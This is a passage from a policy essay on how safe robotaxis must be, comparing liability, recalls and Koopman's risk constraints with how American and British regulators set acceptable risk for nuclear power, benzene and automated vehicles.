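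Companies also have a lot to lose. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. A driverless car has no driver to share the blame, so the company operating it should have more reason to be careful.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its whole business after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Within weeks, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The loss was a clear warning to other firms, but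 customers weren't the main source of the pressure on Cruise.

American developers largely decide for themselves when their software is ready. Before Aurora started driverless truck deliveries in Texas in 2025, it completed its own safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. It reported in 2022 that the software avoided 75 per cent of collisions in simulated scenarios and the model avoided 62.5 per cent.

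The comparison is demanding, since real drivers get tired and look at their phones. But Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, notes that the model covers only responses after a conflict has become visible. He would also ask whether the car had already slowed down because the street was full of pedestrians. The trade-off between safety and mobility mostly concerns that earlier choice of speed, so a company can do very well on Waymo's test without showing that it chose the right balance.

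Developers also have a commercial interest in how speed is balanced against safety. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) observes that faster driving would let robotaxis make more trips and more profit, but might be more dangerous. If passengers value speed, competition may push all the companies toward faster driving.

### What American regulators can do

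Federal law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards and sell a model without prior federal approval. Those standards have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and airbags, while states judged whether drivers were competent. Some states now have a similar role for software. California requires permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A state that issues permits can attach conditions before deployment and suspend a permit afterwards, as California did with Cruise.

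NHTSA's main powers apply once the cars are on the road. It can investigate suspected defects and require recalls, and members of the public can petition it to open an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three video links, and the agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October. It had no reports of crashes or injuries.

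Waymo's latest recalls show how this works when a fault is already known. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the fleet-wide recalls that followed cover 4,488 vehicles and that Waymo called them standard steps in its approach to safety. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries and that the company was still developing a remedy.

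The earlier recall over stopped school buses was less successful. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the corrected software. NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. A company can update its fleet quickly, but the update may not work, and the agency may take months to respond.

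Recalls are also a poor tool for governing driving style. They rest on a standard called absence of unreasonable risk, but Koopman points out that in practice they deal with specific defects, such as a slow rear-view camera. Regulators don't usually recall a car because it crashes more often than others for no identifiable reason. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads might become much more dangerous, since most drivers today are older and safer, yet there might be no defect to repair. A fleet that turns left at hard junctions is a similar case, because the software works as its designers intended and people disagree about whether it should make those turns.

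### The harms that liability and sales leave out

Liability would give companies the right incentive if they paid for all the harm they caused. Suppose an empty car can either turn left at a hard junction or take a detour, and the typical injury there is serious, valued at $1.4 million in the federal figures. The expected cost of injuries from the turn is then about 26 cents. The detour costs the company 14 cents to run, plus perhaps 2 cents in lost fares if the car is on its way to a customer. A company that paid for every injury would take the detour, but one that expected to pay for only half of them would choose the left turn, because its expected cost would fall to 13 cents.

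The company might pay for only half the harm because some injured people don't sue and others can't prove that the software was to blame. Courts may also assign part of the fault to the motorcyclist. Koopman complains that when companies assess their own safety, they leave out crashes that weren't their fault, even if the car had time to stop. If another driver runs a red light, Koopman would ask whether the self-driving car could reasonably have avoided the crash. Courts also rarely make a company pay for near misses or for the fear that keeps a parent from letting her child walk to school.

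Sales reflect the interests of people outside the car even less, because those people aren't buying anything. Surveys on crash dilemmas also found that buyers prefer cars that protect their passengers first, and a company that ignored this preference would lose customers to one that served it. Passengers do care about strangers, and many would avoid a company whose cars hit children, but only if they found out about it.

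Customers can't punish a company for crashes they don't know about, which weakens the argument for leaving the choice to them. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The public had never connected the four fatal crashes with those systems. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but the published record was redacted. These reports don't show that the systems caused the crashes, and a rising count may partly reflect more miles driven. Companies are the best-informed decision-makers because they hold the data, but holding it also lets them control much of what others can learn.

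### Risks that a good average hides

Even if all the data were published, people would still have to decide how to judge it. Companies usually appeal to a positive risk balance, the standard that automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Koopman accepts this as a minimum but argues that it can hide "risk hot spots", patterns of incidents that share a characteristic such as the place, the type of victim or the car's mistake.

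Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace every human driver in the United States, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crosswalks in school zones, killed by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman doubts that anyone would accept this. He seems right about the public's reaction, though a utilitarian could answer that 30,000 fewer people die each year. That answer is weaker if engineers could also save most of the children by slowing the cars near schools, an option people can easily overlook if they consider only total deaths.

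A second example is closer to the passenger dial. In it, affluent passengers face no risk of death in their robotaxis, while poorer pedestrians face three times the risk they did when humans drove. Koopman starts from 7,522 American pedestrian deaths in 2022, which would triple to about 22,600. Total road deaths would still fall by more than 40 per cent, but the passengers would receive the whole benefit.

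Waymo's record with pedestrians and cyclists shows no such shift, but its trouble with school buses and closed lanes fits Koopman's description of a hot spot, even without injuries.

Koopman would therefore replace the single measure with a list of constraints. A fleet must satisfy every one, however well it does on the others. It must do no more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles, and it must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. It must avoid crashes at least as well as a competent commercial driver would, and obey the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. He also wants to count harm per head of population as well as per mile, because cheap robotaxis could draw people away from safer buses and trains. Once a fleet satisfies all the constraints, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

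Such a list could rule out a fleet that would save more lives than the one it permits, and Koopman accepts this. The list also doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is substantial or which groups count. He wants the people affected to have a say in both the measures and the thresholds, and they would have none if a passenger or a company chose alone.

The dial needs limits of this kind too. Suppose a city allows the brisk setting as long as the whole fleet remains safer than human drivers, and most of the passengers who choose it commute past the same school. The fleet could meet this condition every year even if the children who cross the street there were in more danger than before.

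## The case for expert regulators, and how they have set acceptable risk

Koopman's constraints would stop a fleet from substantially raising the danger to schoolchildren, but someone still has to decide how large an increase is substantial. A legislature could give that decision to a specialist agency. Supporters expect specialists to choose better than voters, passengers or companies. Regulators of nuclear power and workplace chemicals have set acceptable levels of risk for decades, and their record helps to test that claim.

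### Mistakes about facts and disagreements about values

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued for expert regulators in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He thought that public fear drove Congress to pass rigid laws, that agencies then issued erratic rules based on uncertain science, and that the results made people more fearful. In one of his examples, a waste site in New Hampshire was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Another $9.3 million of cleanup would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small corps of career officials, insulated from politics, who would compare risks across agencies and shift effort to where it would save the most lives.

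The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar view in *Risk and Reason* (2002). He argued that people overestimate vivid dangers and overlook the harm that precautions can do, and that cost-benefit analysis helps correct both mistakes. Half the respondents in one survey wanted self-driving cars to carry about a hundredth of the current traffic risk, but a regulator who insisted on that would keep cars already safer than human drivers off the road until they met the standard. Sunstein wanted officials to respond to people's considered values but not to their factual errors.

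The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette had already objected to this kind of argument in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that calling a risk acceptable is a value judgement, and that scientific training gives nobody special standing to make it. An engineer can estimate that turning left at hard junctions causes one injury per 5.6 million turns, but she can't tell from her training whether saving 62,000 hours of travel is worth that injury. Shrader-Frechette added that experts make errors of judgement too, especially when they have little data.

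In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies combine analysis with public deliberation from the start. People who live with a risk would then help decide which harms the analysts study. Parents near a difficult junction may mostly want to know whether their children can walk to school alone, which they couldn't learn from an accurate count of injuries. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance*, a book chapter on preventing disasters, argues that deliberation can also reduce the effect of distorted fears. If so, a society can avoid the mistakes that worried Breyer and Sunstein without handing its decisions to experts.

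Breyer's side has a good answer to Estlund's question "what makes you boss?", because a legislature can put the experts in charge by law. Few people on either side deny that experts should estimate the risks, but they disagree about how much of the value judgement a legislature may also delegate to them.

### The American safety goals

Congress left nearly all of the decision about acceptable risk from nuclear power to regulators. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public and let the Atomic Energy Commission decide what that meant, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For two decades regulators required cautious designs with several layers of protection but didn't say how much risk remained. They had no method for calculating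 a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The agency's advisory committee of reactor specialists proposed a trial set of numerical safety criteria in 1980. The NRC's history calls choosing such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", which is close to Shrader-Frechette's view.

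Other proposals came from the industry. Chauncey Starr, who had tried to infer acceptable risk from accident records in 1969, was now at the Electric Power Research Institute. He suggested an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, a risk he thought people normally accept in daily life. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, suggested one in 100,000 for the most exposed person. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, invited comments on a draft in 1982, and tested a revised version for two years from 1983.

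The commissioners, whom presidents had appointed, issued the final policy in August 1986. It states that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
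- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed converts these into yearly chances of one in 2 million for a prompt death and one in 500,000 for a fatal cancer. It bases those figures on a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of dying in some other accident and a one-in-500 yearly chance of dying of cancer.

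Many industry commenters had wanted 1 per cent instead of 0.1. The commissioners explained that 0.1 per cent was low enough for people living or working near a plant to have "no special concern" about it, but added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. They could have defended 0.2 per cent in the same words, so the number rests on a judgement about what ought to worry a plant's neighbours.

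The objectives also reflect a moral choice about how to count people. The cancer objective allows an average of one death every five years if 100,000 people live within ten miles, and two a year if a million do. A contractualist who compares people one at a time could accept this, because each neighbour's risk is the same, but a cost-benefit analyst would want more safety at the crowded site.

The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Including distant residents with almost no exposure would have lowered the average and hidden a higher risk close to the plant. NRC staff and the advisory committee preferred ten miles, and the commissioners agreed. Voters might easily have missed this technical problem, which counts in favour of involving experts.

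The policy influenced regulations, though it "was not a regulation" itself, as Travers (2001) told the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The agency has used it mainly to decide whether to make existing plants install improvements. If a plant already gives adequate protection, the agency has to show that an improvement would add substantially to safety and justify its cost. The staff use figures derived from the goals to screen proposals, so the goals help determine when the agency should stop requiring improvements. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to use as licensing requirements.

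Travers, the agency's senior staff official, recommended a revised policy in 2001, but the commissioners turned it down. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the staff suggested that the NRC might develop a similar policy for damage to property outside a plant. The commissioners chose to update their guidance on costs and benefits instead. The wording of the safety goals hasn't changed since 1986.

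The NRC's two 1986 objectives remain in force in 2026 as a policy, though builders of new reactors may propose other measures for the agency to approve. Congress called for new licensing rules for advanced reactors in 2019, and this March the commissioners adopted an optional set, Part 53, after nearly six years of work and dozens of public meetings (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*). One member of the public asked the agency to include the two objectives in the rule, to put health above efficiency, and another asked for a definite set of numbers. The agency refused both requests. It replied that the objectives are one acceptable approach, that applicants may propose others, and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is "safe enough" (NRC 2026).

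Recent events also raise doubts about whether regulators can be insulated from politics. Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reports that President Trump removed the former chairman of the NRC, even though it is an independent agency. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", and the final rule is planned for 31 December (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). This does not prove that political pressure produced the proposal, which may have technical merit. But Breyer's officials would be insulated only as long as politicians left them alone.

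### Britain's limits and the duty to go below them

In Britain, a public inquiry prompted regulators to publish the risk levels they considered tolerable. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, issue guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) states that people had until then tended to regard such questions as a matter for experts. Some experts thought the public couldn't understand the figures, or that discussing them would only provoke objections.

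Parliament had already set the main duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators also describe this as keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the courts had interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The duty therefore favours safety more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

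HSE's director general, John Rimington, led the group that added numbers to this duty. Its members included a psychologist, a radiation specialist and a company chairman. HSE published a first version in 1988, invited comments and published them all. The 1992 revision contains these levels:

| Yearly chance of death | Role in the scheme | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | The most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepts |
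| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for a member of the public near any large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A public inquiry's finding, which HSE thought achievable |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

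HSE will not tolerate a risk above the limits in ordinary circumstances. Below the limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until further precautions are no longer reasonably practicable. Once the risk falls to about one in a million, HSE stops expecting improvements that cost money. HSE calls the range between these levels "tolerable" instead of "acceptable", because people put up with such a risk for the benefits that come with it but expect someone to keep it under review.

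Michael Barnes, the barrister who led the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point, proposed the one-in-100,000 benchmark as the limit for members of the public. HSE adopted it for new nuclear stations but kept one in 10,000 for industry in general. Barnes also proposed that a plant's workers should face an average risk of no more than one in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether the company counts people such as temporary staff or those who don't work with radiation. The average risk within the 50-mile circle around American plants likewise depended on who was counted.

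The British scheme would treat the two kinds of junction in the left-turn example differently, although it was not designed for road traffic. Suppose one in six of the motorcyclist's possible injuries would be fatal. If she encounters ten average left turns a day and bears all their risk, her yearly chance of death is about one in 16,000, which is within the public limit. If all ten are at hard junctions, it is about one in 9,000, which exceeds the limit, and the company would have to reroute some cars whatever that cost.

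Even within the limit, the company would have to consider the detour. The passenger's 40 seconds are worth about six times the injury cost that the detour avoids at a hard junction, and about 50 times at an easy one. A regulator could reasonably decide that only the 50-to-one ratio is grossly disproportionate, and so require the detour only at hard junctions. But the law doesn't specify what ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, so this would be a value judgement as well as a technical one.

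To justify its limits, HSE treats the risks that workers run as evidence of what they accept, as Starr did, although a roofer may run a one-in-1,000 risk because he needs the wages. HSE also thought it clear that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, but another regulator might have found a factor of five or twenty just as clear.

In its document, HSE described final judgements about tolerability as "not matters for experts alone" and left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. But Parliament had enacted only the general duty, and HSE chose the numbers.

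HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme beyond nuclear power in 2001. An earlier discussion version had drawn more than 150 responses, many from groups of interested parties. None identified an industry in which the proposed tolerability criteria would cause difficulties, and HSE took the comments into account in the final document. The legal duty is still in force in 2026, and HSE's current advice for sites that could have major accidents, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, still draws on the 2001 document. The UK government's wider guide for officials, *Managing risks to the public*, tells them to find out what people are concerned about, and why, alongside the technical analysis.

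American and British regulators studied much the same technology but set different figures for acceptable risk. Together, the two American objectives allow a yearly risk of about one in 400,000 for a plant's nearest neighbours. Britain's benchmark for new stations is four times as high, and its general limit is 40 times as high. The comparison is rough, because the American figures are goals and the British limit is a boundary that companies must try to stay well below. Even so, reactor science left both groups of experts with a wide range of figures to choose from.

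### Benzene and the burden of proof

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, tried to avoid choosing an acceptable level of risk. Congress had told it in 1970 to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. For toxic substances, it had to protect every employee from serious harm as far as feasible. OSHA presumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it set the limit for each one as low as industry could manage.

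In 1978 OSHA applied this policy to benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. It lowered the limit from ten parts per million of air, which it had taken in 1971 from a voluntary national standard, to one part per million. OSHA held public hearings, but it had asked people whether the lower limit was feasible, not whether the existing one was dangerous. It estimated that companies would spend $266 million on equipment and up to $205 million on first-year running costs. The new limit would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

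The petroleum industry challenged the rule, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the main opinion that a workplace can be safe and still carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking these activities unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA therefore had to show that the existing exposure more likely than not posed a significant risk.

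Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapours containing benzene had a one-in-1,000 chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to act. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a level between them. He wrote that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could rely on the best available evidence without waiting for deaths or scientific certainty.

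OSHA may have had enough evidence to pass this test. Industry witnesses testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to about one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens's second example. OSHA lost because it relied on its general policy about cancer and made no finding about the size of this risk. The court expressed no view on what finding the evidence would have supported.

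The justices disagreed sharply about who should decide. ELR's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, a law reporter's summary, describes three separate opinions from the majority. Chief Justice Warren Burger emphasised the agency's wide discretion to judge significance once it had considered the facts. Justice Lewis Powell would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought that Congress had given the agency too little guidance and should have made the hard choice itself. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, accused the majority of ignoring the law's plain meaning. He argued that voters and legislators, not judges, should correct any unwise law that Congress had passed.

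A year later, the US Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust. The Court accepted the government's argument that Congress had already balanced costs and benefits when it required as much protection as was feasible. OSHA didn't have to repeat that balancing for each substance, but it still had to find a significant risk before setting a limit. According to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA decided in 1985 not to tighten limits for mills that process cottonseed because it found too little evidence of a significant risk.

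OSHA eventually produced the missing analysis for benzene and in 1987 adopted the limit of one part per million again. The ruling thus delayed the lower limit by nine years. Both that limit and the significant-risk test still apply. The ruling also led OSHA to use Stevens's one-in-1,000 example as a guide to which risks are significant, although Stevens had tried to prevent this. OSHA uses the figure even though no scientist had derived it and nobody had consulted the public about it.

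British law instead puts the burden of proof on the employer, who, if HSE prosecutes under the 1974 Act, has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This difference matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual for a new technology. A robotaxi company that has made a million left turns at hard junctions should expect to have caused about 0.2 injuries, so its record can't show whether the turns are too dangerous. The cars will keep turning left if the regulator has to prove a significant risk, but will probably detour round the block if the company has to justify not doing so.

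### Who supplied the authority

Experts did most of the work of setting the risk levels in all three cases, but they didn't have sole control of the numbers. Two of the most influential numbers came from lawyers. Barnes proposed the one-in-100,000 benchmark, and Stevens gave the one-in-1,000 example. The NRC and HSE both published numerical levels after outside inquiries told them to make their reasoning public, and OSHA had to quantify the risk of benzene after it lost in court.

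Elected bodies authorised the regulators but said little about what level of risk was acceptable. Congress wrote "adequate protection" and "feasible", and Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable". Neither voted on 0.1 per cent, one in 10,000 or one part per million. Members of the public could comment, but workshops and written consultations mostly attract organisations with staff to take part and a stake in the result. By the five conditions for a legitimate threshold, the regulators did well on authorisation, fairly well on published reasons and less well on hearing the people exposed to the risk.

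The record partly supports Breyer. The American goals have lasted 40 years, and specialists noticed that averages can hide a high risk to a few people. But whenever regulators had to explain why a level was low enough, they appealed to what neighbours should worry about or what workers already put up with, and Shrader-Frechette thought experts had no special standing to make those judgements.

A legislature could therefore delegate less than Congress and Parliament did without having to do the engineering itself. For robotaxis, it could vote on which risks to compare, whether to limit the risk to each person or only the total risk, and who must prove what when evidence is limited. The agency would then work out which junctions meet those rules.

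## Britain's attempt to set a standard by political means

British ministers are now deciding how safe a self-driving car has to be, under a 2024 Act of Parliament. In 2018, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, how Britain should regulate these vehicles. After three public consultations, they concluded in their final report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), that acceptable safety is "essentially a political question, best taken by ministers".

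### Three standards and no majority

In their third consultation, the Law Commissions asked which of three standards was most appropriate. They received 89 answers, mostly from organisations such as insurers, law firms, developers and road-safety groups.

| Proposed standard, strictest first | Responses in favour |
|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | 22 |
| As safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident | 5 |
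| Safer overall than the average human driver | 24 |
| A modified version or another approach | 38 |

All respondents agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, and none argued that economic or social benefits would justify more injuries. Their minimum was therefore a positive risk balance, however small the margin. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents the industry, wanted to start with that standard, provided that the cars also avoided unreasonable risks. Like RAND, it thought that a stricter one would lead to more deaths by delaying the cars.

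A positive risk balance is a lower bar than it may sound, because a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 drivers have 20 crashes a year, and that 90 careful drivers have nine of those crashes while the other ten drivers have 11. The average is 0.2 crashes per driver, but the careful drivers average only 0.1. A self-driving car 5 per cent safer than average would have 0.19 crashes a year, almost twice the rate for nine-tenths of drivers.

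The Law Commissions also objected to a standard as low as the average of all human driving, good and bad, because the public would have to accept, as a normal consequence of the technology, an occasional crash as bad as one caused by a drunk driver. Britain treats a death caused by a drunk driver as a crime. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. A self-driving car has no driver to imprison, and a regulator would suspend the cars' authorisation only if they fell below the standard.

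Some respondents wanted more than any of the three standards. Transport for London asked for cars that were safer than a competent and careful driver and kept improving. The Institute of Highway Engineers wanted at least 75 per cent fewer casualties per kilometre on the same types of road. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that cars should start out 5 per cent safer than human drivers, with another 5 per cent added every other year.

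"Safer than the average driver" was the most popular answer among respondents to the Law Commissions, with 27 per cent support, but many of the others thought it too low. The Commissions took this disagreement as a reason to leave the decision to elected politicians rather than adopt the most popular answer.

Respondents were more united about who should decide. In the Law Commissions' analysis of responses to *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 59 of 82 agreed that the transport secretary should decide, on a specialist regulator's advice, whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. Seven disagreed and 16 gave other answers. The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scotland's courtroom lawyers, called this "quintessentially a policy decision rather than a legal or technical decision". The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that the minister is "ultimately just one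 person, who is politically appointed" and under conflicting pressures, and suggested a board instead. Two other organisations said the government's decisions about smart motorways, some of which have no permanent hard shoulder, were a reason not to trust ministers with such questions.

But the 59 had agreed to something slightly different from what the Law Commissions finally recommended. The question was about approving a particular vehicle, and many respondents didn't want to leave that to politicians' discretion. The final report therefore recommended that a minister publish a measurable safety standard, and that regulators apply it to individual vehicles and check whether they meet it on the road. This answers Pinsent Masons better than the original proposal did, because the minister makes the value judgement and leaves the testing to specialists.

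### What Parliament decided

Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. The original bill contained only the second aim, and the government added the first while the bill was in the House of Lords.

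Robotaxis can meet the first aim and fail the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary cars injure one person per 5 million passenger miles, robotaxis that match a careful driver injure one per 10 million, and buses injure one per 20 million. If robotaxis take 100 million passenger miles from ordinary cars, injuries fall from 20 to 10. If they take those miles from buses, injuries rise from 5 to 10, even though every robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. With these numbers, robotaxis meet the second aim only if more than a third of the miles come from cars.

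Parliament thus set a minimum standard and let the minister set a higher one. It didn't adopt the Law Commissions' recommendation that the standard be measurable. But section 38 requires the minister to monitor the vehicles' performance and publish a yearly report, which must cover how far that performance is consistent with the principles.

### Why the draft chose a careful and competent driver

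The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the minimum Parliament allowed, a level of safety equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers. It then sets out ten principles. For example, the cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code (Britain's official guide to using the road), anticipate hazards, behave predictably and take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision.

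Opinion had remained divided since the Law Commissions' report. When an earlier government proposed the same standard in 2022, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. The department asked again in a call for evidence between June and September 2025. Some respondents thought the standard was not ambitious enough for machines that never get tired, while others thought it struck a reasonable balance between safety and early deployment.

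The department's first argument for the "careful and competent driver" standard is that such a driver is better than the average one, who may be distracted, drunk or careless. Cars that met the standard should therefore reduce casualties. The department cites Waymo, which recorded 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in America, though it notes that the figures come from one company and may not apply to others or to Britain.

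The department's second argument is that a higher standard would probably slow down authorisation, so the public would wait longer for any reduction in casualties. RAND reasons the same way but models scenarios, whereas the department doesn't estimate how long the delay would be or how many people would be hurt in the meantime. The department's evidence from Waymo also weakens the argument a little, because a company with 85 per cent fewer serious crashes could probably meet a stricter standard, and the companies most likely to be held up are those whose cars are less safe.

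The third argument is that sharing a standard with other countries would make it cheaper for companies to enter the British market and let the same cars operate in several countries. A stricter British standard would add requirements that companies don't face elsewhere. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, through which governments agree common rules for vehicles, has drafted a regulation on automated driving that also uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark. If countries adopt it, the department expects it to come into force in early 2027.

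This gives some weight to a decision made outside Parliament, which several of the Law Commissions' respondents had wanted to avoid. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA thought that countries should agree on how to test the cars but judge for themselves which results their people would accept. Britain has a particular reason to judge for itself because its roads are unusually safe. The Law Commissions noted that some American states and European Union countries have road death rates over four times higher. The draft partly addresses this by requiring any comparison with human drivers to represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so the same phrase can mean a higher level of safety in Britain than elsewhere.

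The department also objects that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent driving. But it concedes that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. It solved that problem by listing behaviours and could have done the same for a higher standard, although it found that respondents described both standards in much the same terms.

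### Why the draft contains no number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly because early fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met it. Official statistics also miss some collisions and are less reliable for some police areas than for others. Casualty figures become available only after people have been hurt, so a minister deciding whether to authorise a new car wouldn't have them for that car.

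If a small fleet goes a year without a death or serious injury, the minister learns very little about how safe it is. In 2023 Britain had about one death or serious injury for every 11 million miles of traffic. Suppose a company tests 100 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year. Over those 5 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as average traffic would be involved in about 0.45 such casualties on average, and would have a 64 per cent chance of finishing the year with none. A fleet twice as safe would have an 80 per cent chance.

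That changes as fleets grow. Over 220 million miles, an average fleet would be involved in about 20 deaths or serious injuries. If a fleet were involved in only ten, luck would be an unlikely explanation. Waymo has already driven more miles than that in the United States. Less serious collisions are more common, so a difference in their rate would be detectable sooner.

The department's reasons therefore justify waiting for a number, but not doing without one permanently. The Law Commissions had made the same distinction. They accepted that regulators couldn't measure a car's safety precisely before deployment, and expected the standard to matter most afterwards, when regulators would have the data to enforce it. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, supports the draft but wants clear definitions and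 objective metrics to go with it.

For now, the department would judge how the cars drive. It reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars will collectively be as safe as such drivers. That may not follow, because software makes different mistakes from people, as several respondents to the Law Commissions pointed out. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is an example. A test of how well a car does what people do may miss the errors that only a machine would make.

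### Risk to particular groups

The Law Commissions thought that self-driving cars should not increase the risk to any existing group of road users, even if they saved lives overall. In its commentary, the department agrees that better road safety shouldn't come at any group's expense. But under the weaker wording of the draft principle, cars should improve road safety for all while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

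TfL told the Law Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars. Suppose that self-driving cars halved the number for people in cars and raised the number for the other group by 5 per cent. There would be about 290 fewer deaths and serious injuries in cars and about 160 more outside them, a net fall of about 130. The cars would have a positive risk balance but would fail the Law Commissions' test. Under the draft principle, someone would have to decide whether 5 per cent is disproportionate, and the draft doesn't specify what the increase should be in proportion to.

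The principle applies to groups, not individuals. Motorcyclists as a whole could be safer even if one who passes a dangerous junction every day was at greater risk. A limit on the yearly risk to any one person, like the one HSE uses for people living near industrial plants, would protect that rider better, but the draft sets no such limit.

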